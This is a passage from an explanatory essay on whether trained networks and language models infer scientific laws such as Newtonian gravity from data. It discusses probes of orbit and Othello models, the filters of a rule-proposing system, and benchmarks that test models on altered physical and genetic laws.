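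The probe tests only whether the network's extrapolations depend on the right things. It does not score them as right or wrong, because 100 examples are consistent with many extrapolations. The network failed this test, making similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues ran a simpler version on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. One score measures whether a network gives the same answer for two games that lead to the same board. The other measures whether it gives different answers for different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time but scored 0.70 and 0.62. On a simpler task, tracking a marker along a row of five squares, a transformer's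 moves were always legal, but it scored 0.48 and 0.68. When they fine-tuned Othello networks to draw the board, the boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks seem to keep only the information about the board that they need to predict the next move.

In the Othello tests, a transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, better than the trained one on both measures. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both networks to report which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. So training had taught the network something useful about the board that these scores do not capture. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of an Othello network's internal activity recovers the board with 98.6 per cent accuracy, provided that it labels pieces as "mine" and "theirs"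 rather than black and white. Vafa and colleagues would answer that many things may be readable inside a network, but reading them out does not show which ones it uses to extrapolate.

### No law to contradict

The quadratic formula for the planets directly contradicts Kepler's law, whereas the orbit network, before fine-tuning, implies nothing about forces. The closest it comes to a hypothesis is that every planet will be where its output puts it, and in the tests that were run, this agreed with Newton's theory to within a small margin.

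The conflict appears only when someone asks a new question, and the answer then depends partly on the examples used to ask it. Until then, a consistency clause or a theorem prover has nothing to check against background knowledge. More orbits would not have exposed the problem, because every path in the training data was an ellipse, and Kepler's laws, with the right constant for each star, reproduce the data exactly without using force. Vafa (2025) makes the same point about history, that Newton did not add much to Kepler for someone who cares only about orbits. Newton's laws also cover pendulums and cannonballs, which is why Vafa thinks new tasks are the right test. An astronomer who knew only Kepler's laws would also have failed that test.

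Success at one task can hide similar gaps in other networks. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines programs that learn to control simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, partly by predicting what their actions will do. Some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps.

### Can the positions reveal the masses?

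The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path hardly does. An orbit's semi-major axis a, in astronomical units, and its period T, in years, give the star's mass as a³/T² solar masses. They don't give the planet's mass, because a light planet and one 10,000 times heavier trace practically the same ellipse. The simulated planets' masses varied by that factor, so their positions alone did not determine the forces on them.

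Vafa and colleagues addressed this in two ways. In the test of force strength, they gave the network the force at two moments in every test orbit. Since m₁m₂ is constant throughout an orbit, one labelled force is enough to determine it, and the remaining forces then depend only on distance. They also trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly around their common centre, so their distances from it give the ratio of the masses, and a³/T² gives the sum. This network did no better on the probe, and the formula PySR found for its forces was m₁/exp(r). The objection still partly applies to the original version of the probe, in which the oracle received the planet's mass and the network had no access to it.

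Mass cannot explain errors in the direction of the force, because gravity always points from the planet to the star. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer of almost the same size on 100,000 orbits and fine-tuned it with 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is at right angles. The average was 0.337, equivalent to every prediction being about 70 degrees off. A version that predicted positions relative to the star, with extra training on how those positions change from one moment to the next, reached 0.544, or about 57 degrees off. These force results come from a single training run of each network, on far fewer orbits than Vafa and colleagues used, but they support the same conclusion.

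### Was the network set up to fail?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure on the 7,000 bins. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. When Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout of a bin's location had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate locations, the network cannot work out a planet's distance or the inverse-square force that depends on it.

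The bins are also too coarse to show the force clearly. If the Earth moved the same distance in the same direction as in the previous week, it would end up about 0.0145 AU from where the Sun's pull takes it, which is about the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). For Neptune the difference is about 1/900 of a bin. To predict Neptune's next position from these data, a network has to use a long stretch of the path, and an ellipse is a good way to summarize that stretch.

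Liu and colleagues then trained smaller networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to the past positions so that the networks learned to recover from their own errors. What these networks encoded depended on how much of the past they could see. With 100 positions, the dimensions of the ellipse were readable almost perfectly from the network's activity (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions it was the other way round, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. This makes sense, because for a short interval Δt

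next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

so a network that sees only two positions needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This explains well why the original network did not need forces, but it does not show that a network can discover gravitation. Liu and colleagues gave the network two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more. Every orbit had the same central mass, so the force varied only with position. They also read the force out of the network rather than testing the network on a new task. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that encoded forces, so anyone choosing between them by fit would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

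Regularities in the orbits seem easier for a network to learn than the law of gravitation. *JEPA-Anything* reports a network, trained on simulated positions and velocities, whose internal frequencies vary with orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 that Kepler's third law requires. This is encouraging, but a network that predicts orbits well has to get their periods right, and the researchers knew which relation to look for.

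Fine-tuning may also do damage, since it changes the parameters that hold whatever the network has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". Vafa and colleagues reply that people use such networks by adapting them to new tasks, so the behaviour after adaptation is what matters. When they varied the number of fine-tuning steps for Othello from 10 to 500, the transformer's scores changed only modestly. Their reply answers the practical question of whether the network is a good starting point for physics, but not whether gentler methods would find more in it.

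### Would a larger model do better?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling a network with 109 million parameters a foundation model, because the term usually refers to very large general-purpose models and the largest language models are about 10,000 times bigger. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments in each of five solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten of those moments, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

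This is weak evidence about size. The experiment was small, all three models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, and the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" without mentioning forces. But the pattern was not hard to find. In the prompt that the paper reproduces, one labelled position is (−26.06, −7.01), with an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that outcome by the squared distance from the star, 728.3, gives 0.0212, and a second labelled position gives the same product. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Companies train such models on text that states the inverse-square law many times, and the prompt mentioned that the planet was orbiting the Sun.

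## Language models that propose rules in words

A language model has two advantages over the orbit network. It can state a rule in ordinary words, which a person or another program can compare with a law, and it has learned from text that includes most of the laws people have written down. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tried to use both advantages, in the work that gave "indiscriminate confirmation" its second meaning.

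### One proposer and four filters

The researchers began with DEER, a dataset of 1,200 pairs, each made up of a rule and a fact that supports it. One of them wrote the rules, on topics from zoology to physics, and collected six supporting passages from the web for each. For example, the rule that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure is paired with passages on how the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews catch their prey. Four graduate students checked the pairs and found that the fact was enough to suggest the rule in 95.5 per cent of them.

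The system has five parts, each of them a language model. One reads the facts and proposes rules that fit a template, such as "If …, then …". Four others act as filters:

- The deductive consistency evaluator checks whether the rule conflicts with the facts.
- The indiscriminate confirmation handler checks whether the rule reflects reality.
- The generalization checker tests whether the rule covers more than the facts do.
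- The triviality detector rejects incomplete sentences and rules whose second half repeats the first.

The consistency evaluator and the generalization checker read both the rule and the facts. The handler and the triviality detector read only the rule.

Yang and colleagues also give the system a Bayesian reading. Apart from a constant, the probability of a rule given the facts is

P(facts | rule) × P(rule).

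The two filters that use the facts take the place of the first factor, and the two that use only the rule take the place of the second, the prior. This division makes sense because only priors can separate hypotheses that entail the same evidence, and checking whether a rule reflects reality is one way to get a prior.

The correspondence is loose, however. The chance that a rule is more general than some facts is not the probability of those facts given the rule. The filters also use thresholds, and a rule has to pass all of them. Under Bayes' rule, strong evidence can make up for a low prior, but this system rejects any rule that falls below the handler's threshold, however well it fits, as if its prior were zero.

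Most of the experiments used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues tested it as a filter with only instructions and examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on 546 proposed rules that one of the researchers had labelled. The table gives the share of surviving rules that were acceptable and the share of all acceptable rules that survived (the recall).

| Filters in use | Acceptable, prompted | Acceptable, fine-tuned | Recall, prompted | Recall, fine-tuned |
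|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | – | 100% | – |
| Consistency evaluator | 45.9% | 59.8% | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| Indiscriminate confirmation handler | 45.2% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Generalization checker | 48.5% | 53.3% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Triviality detector | 46.1% | 48.1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| All four | 48.1% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-J proposed 200 rules, of which 90 (45 per cent) were acceptable. This was a good result for its time, since a program that filled the templates with random phrases from the facts reached 9 per cent. The prompted handler did not improve on it, because 14 of the 32 rules it removed were acceptable, about as many as if it had removed rules at random. When judging whether a rule reflects reality, it was right 56 per cent of the time, while a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 60 per cent of the time.

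Fine-tuning raised the handler's accuracy to 70.5 per cent, and the handler then removed 87 rules, 65 of them bad. All four fine-tuned filters together left 70 rules, 49 of them acceptable, but they also removed 41 acceptable rules. Yang and colleagues do not think this loss matters much, because the proposer can easily write more rules. They leave open whether the filters might remove good rules of some particular type.

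These scores are outdated. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-J with the newer LLaMA, its proposals were already so sound that the prompted filters removed hardly any. Which good rules the filters discard is still an open question, and it remains relevant because it concerns the filter's design rather than the model's size.

### Judging a rule from memory

A handler that has learned the known laws never sees the notebook, but it can still reject the claim that the sealed wheel creates energy. Three hundred more entries would therefore not change its verdict. It could also reject the quadratic if it connected the formula with Kepler's law. This check suits someone who wants an opinion on a design for a perpetual motion machine. A model that judged the design by how well it accounted for the inventor's observations would give bad advice.

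The handler, like the consistency clause, would let through unfounded claims that contradict nothing known, such as the one about the planets of Sirius. Yang and colleagues looked at 100 rules that had passed all four filters and found some that were only partly right. The system had inferred from facts about durian and two other fruits that a fruit with a strong smell probably tastes good. Another rule was that a moving wire induces a voltage, which is true only in a magnetic field.

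A rule that is both true and new is the hardest to score. Suppose the handler were a model trained only on texts written before 1900, and a physicist proposed that moving clocks run slow. The handler would compare the rule with the account of time in those texts and give it a low score, as it would a false rule. A handler retrained on textbooks that included the rule would accept it, but by then the score would no longer be needed. If the training texts contain nothing relevant to a rule, the score can reflect little more than how much the rule resembles familiar sentences.

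Yang and colleagues write that a language model does not interact directly with the world, so it might need to run experiments to check a new scientific hypothesis. Letting the handler read the facts would not be enough alone, because the facts fit both a mistaken rule and a real discovery. The model would also have to judge when the facts are strong enough to overturn what it has learned. Researchers have since tested several of the abilities this would take, using tasks that a model cannot solve from memory.

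### Explaining everything the long way round

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) uses worlds of invented creatures, so that a model can't rely on remembered laws. In one world, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are rainy, and the model has to propose hypotheses that explain why.

The intended answer is that all dalpists are rainy. But "rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy, and Jerry is rainy" entails the same three observations, and so does repeating them. Sun and Saparov therefore score an answer in three ways. It is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it matches the intended hypothesis exactly. Its quality is the average number of times the explanations use each of its hypotheses, divided by the same average for the intended answer. Three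 explanations use the hypothesis about dalpists, while only one uses each part of the three-part answer, so the three-part answer has a quality of one third.

The test set, INABHYD, has more than 2,000 such questions, which get harder as the family tree of creatures gains levels. With one level and one missing hypothesis, the models scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of correctness. With several hypotheses to find, the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 when the tree went from one level to two, although the average number of missing hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, every model still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but almost none found the intended set. A later revision added GPT-5.4. Like OpenAI's older o3, it was nearly perfect at explaining the observations on small trees but was clearly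 less often strongly correct. Common mistakes included reversing a rule (all mammals are cats) and offering an observation as its own explanation.

So the models often satisfied the bare principle of hypothetical induction but missed the extra condition. That condition is a convention of the test, though. The intended answer implies that gergits are rainy, but no gergit appears among the observations, and a cautious reasoner might conclude only that rompuses and sarpers are rainy. The bolder answer is right in this test because the program that wrote the question started from it. People seem to prefer it too. Three annotators each chose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions, and the quality score agreed with their majority choice 79 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for a random pick.

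### Trying to refute the guess

The models in INABHYD receive all their observations at the start. A scientist can also collect more, and the choice of what to look for affects which wrong hypotheses survive. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied this by showing people the numbers 2, 4, 6, telling them that the numbers followed a rule, and letting them propose other triples to find out what it was. Most thought of something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which also followed the rule. The rule was any increasing sequence, so no triple that fitted their guess could have shown them that the guess was too narrow.

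*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns this into a game about words, because language models have probably read about the original. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, and has to find the category they share. Here the answer is "animal", but all three are vertebrates, so a player tends to start with a narrower category. Each turn, the player either tests three new items or guesses the category, and another copy of the same model answers. A game lasts up to 20 turns. Twelve models played 100 games each.

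GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 per cent of its games, followed by the open model GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent and GLM-5 with 58. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 41 per cent. Small models that also reason at length before answering did worst, with 21 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and 12 for GPT-5-Nano. All of these models have newer successors, so the ranking matters less than why some did better than others.

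Success depended mostly on how often the models proposed items that they expected to break their own guess. Models that answer without extended reasoning chose items that fitted their guess in 66 to 82 per cent of their tests, while GPT-5.2-Chat did so in 27 per cent. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games and estimated that a typical player wins about 71 per cent of games if a quarter of its tests use items that fit its guess, and about 24 per cent if three quarters do. Wrong answers from the copy of the language model that gave the feedback made almost no difference.

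This is a correlation, and the games by design favour testing items that don't fit the guess, since the starting items nearly always suggest too narrow a rule. If the guess is too broad, the useful test is an item that fits it. Bertolazzi and colleagues analysed the games turn by turn and confirmed that the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns for almost every model. The difference also appears within a single model. About 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were of items that fitted its guess in the games it won, compared with about 50 per cent in the games it lost.

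In 23 of the 25 games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat at least once considered a rule about the words themselves, for example that the names all start with the same letter. Such a rule can fit three items perfectly, but like "grue" it groups things in a way that does not help predict anything else about them. The stronger models usually dropped such rules or did not consider them in the games they won.

### When the data contradict the textbook

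Using invented creatures removes the influence of memory, so to find out what happens when memory and data conflict, researchers have to change something the model has learned.

In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) test whether models can infer a genetic code that differs from the real one. Living cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and nearly every codon stands for one amino acid. In one task of their test set, SIRBench-V1, a model sees a few DNA sequences next to the amino acids they produce and has to write out the table that maps codons to amino acids. In one version of the task, the researchers reassigned the codons at random, except for the start and stop signals.

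| Model | Real code, table correct | Altered code, table correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.1% | 32.1% |

The models' success on the real code clearly came mostly from memory. All three models are old now, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one set to reason at length first, kept the most of its score. The models may have noticed that the real code no longer applied and then failed to work out the new one, which is a laborious puzzle, so the drop does not prove that they clung to the real code. Lin and colleagues also found that asking a model to state a rule before applying it lowered its average score across the seven tasks in the set, for instance from 43.8 to 38.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

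Physics allows a finer test, because a researcher can change a law slightly. NewtonBench, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each hides an altered version of a familiar law, and the model chooses experiments to find it. The set was still in use in November 2026, when *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reported tests on it without measurement noise. One alteration makes gravity weaken with the power 1.5 of the distance instead of the square. For circular orbits the acceleration 4π²a/T² would then be proportional to 1/a^1.5, so T² would be proportional to a^2.5. In our units that gives

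T = a^1.25.

In a world where Jupiter orbited the Sun in 7.86 years instead of 11.87, Kepler's law would contradict the true law. A filter based on remembered laws would keep Kepler's law and reject the true one.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same task in matched pairs of such worlds, one with the real relation and one with an altered relation. Twenty pairs come from classical science, and 24 come from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models had finished training. The study tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, several versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

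In the easier version of the task, the model receives both relations, combined in a formula with an unknown number s. For the planets it might be

T = (1 − s) × a^1.5 + s × a^1.25,

where s is 0 in the real world and 1 in the altered one. Measuring the Earth's period tells the model nothing, since both relations give one year. Measuring Jupiter's settles the matter at once. On the pairs from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra solved more than 95 per cent of these tasks after a single measurement, whether the relation was real or altered. Here the data win.

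In the harder version, the model has to find the relation itself. With four measurements chosen in advance, the nine models recovered the exact real relation in 58.6 per cent of attempts for classical science and 21.3 per cent for the recent papers. For the altered relations, the figures were zero and 8.9 per cent. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own measurements, it found the exact altered relation in one of 60 attempts for classical science and 12 of 72 for the recent papers.

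Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep the models from accepting the altered ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but their other results suggest another cause as well. Four measurements are not enough to determine a formula. Anyone who remembers the real law only has to check that it fits, but in the altered world infinitely many formulas fit and the remembered law is wrong. The alterations can also add terms, which makes the hidden formula harder to find even for someone with no expectations.

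A looser score, which checks only whether the submitted formula predicts unseen cases within a set tolerance, helps to separate these explanations. Given eight measurements chosen in advance, GPT-6 Astra passed on 65.3 per cent of the altered relations from recent papers. Zhao and colleagues had checked that the real relation fails this test in the altered world, so in these cases the model had fitted the data instead of repeating the published law. But the formula it fitted was often not the hidden law. Zhao and colleagues report that powerful models tend to use polynomials, which is also how someone with the figures for Venus, the Earth and Mars arrives at the quadratic.

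Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested fourteen models on 118 problems from current research and found a similar pattern. Their altered laws keep a published formula and add scientifically plausible terms. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, every model recovered the published formula, but none found the added part.

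They also measured how much memory contributes by giving the models only the names of the variables, with no data, and asking for the formula. All fourteen models gave the correct formula for 11 of the 118 problems, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 remembered the most, at 44 per cent. The models recovered the published part of the altered law 92 per cent of the time for problems that every model remembered, against 61 per cent for problems that none remembered. They recovered the complete law only 12 or 13 per cent of the time in both groups, so memory did not help them find the new part.

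Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete altered law, while GPT-6 did so 42 per cent of the time. The models are getting better at this quickly. On a score that also credits partial recovery, GPT-6 was 14 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 9 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

Language models that propose rules in words are weakest when the world contains something that nobody has mentioned. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) tests models on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, some of which contain invisible particles that act like dark matter. The strongest of the eleven models tested by May 2026 passed half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. Le Verrier and Pauli solved problems of this type by proposing the existence of Neptune and the neutrino.

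In all these tests, the model is told to look for a law. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group, removed that instruction in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* Their models move objects and build tools in simulated worlds where, for instance, heavier things fall more slowly, but are not told that anything is unusual. The models left some recorded anomalies uninvestigated and identified the altered laws only in part. A model that overlooks an anomaly never has to choose between the data and the law it remembers, so it keeps the familiar law. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes altered worlds in everyday language, without the vocabulary of modern physics, so that familiar terms give the model no cue to the real rules.

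### Picking the right candidate

The five-part system was designed on the assumption that proposing rules is easy and that success depends on filtering them. Results on research problems partly support this. Huang and colleagues had models look for formulas in real data, then scored every formula each model had tried on data it had not seen. Several of the weaker models had found formulas about as good as those of the best models but submitted worse ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's final answer scored on average 0.14 below the best formula it had tried. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 or 0.04.

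GPT-5.4-mini also had difficulty choosing among separate attempts. It solved each problem several times and then picked the answer it judged best. In groups of five, 60 per cent of its picks were worse than another answer in the group on either fit or scientific validity and no better on the other, so these picks were not sacrificing fit to gain validity.

Scientific validity here means meeting a list of requirements that the researchers took from the published papers, such as staying within physical limits. Fit was a poor guide to validity. When two models submitted formulas for the same problem, the formula that fitted the unseen data better also had the higher validity score only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even when the difference in fit was large, the figure was 66.4 per cent. On a problem in nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting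 formula contained a resonance, a sharp peak at a particular energy, that does not exist. Recent progress has also been slower on validity, where GPT-6 gained only about one point over GPT-5.5, than on recovering altered laws.

A good explanation is not a reliable sign of a correct law either. In one of the hardest settings that Zhao and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact law in 1.4 per cent of attempts and its numerical predictions were very poor, yet its written explanations scored 0.815 out of 1. GPT-6 Astra graded them on whether they described the effects of the inputs correctly and stayed within the evidence. A rule in words can get the direction of an effect right and the amount badly wrong. "Planets farther from the Sun take longer to go round it" is true, and the quadratic agrees with it at every planet's distance.

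Huang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4-mini, which had chosen so badly among its own answers, to judge validity. As a judge, it could run code, reasoned for longer, and was given the list of requirements. On a sample of 135 judgments, it agreed with the majority of five human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The written list of what a formula must satisfy seems to have helped it filter formulas much better than its memory did, though someone had to compile that list from existing papers.
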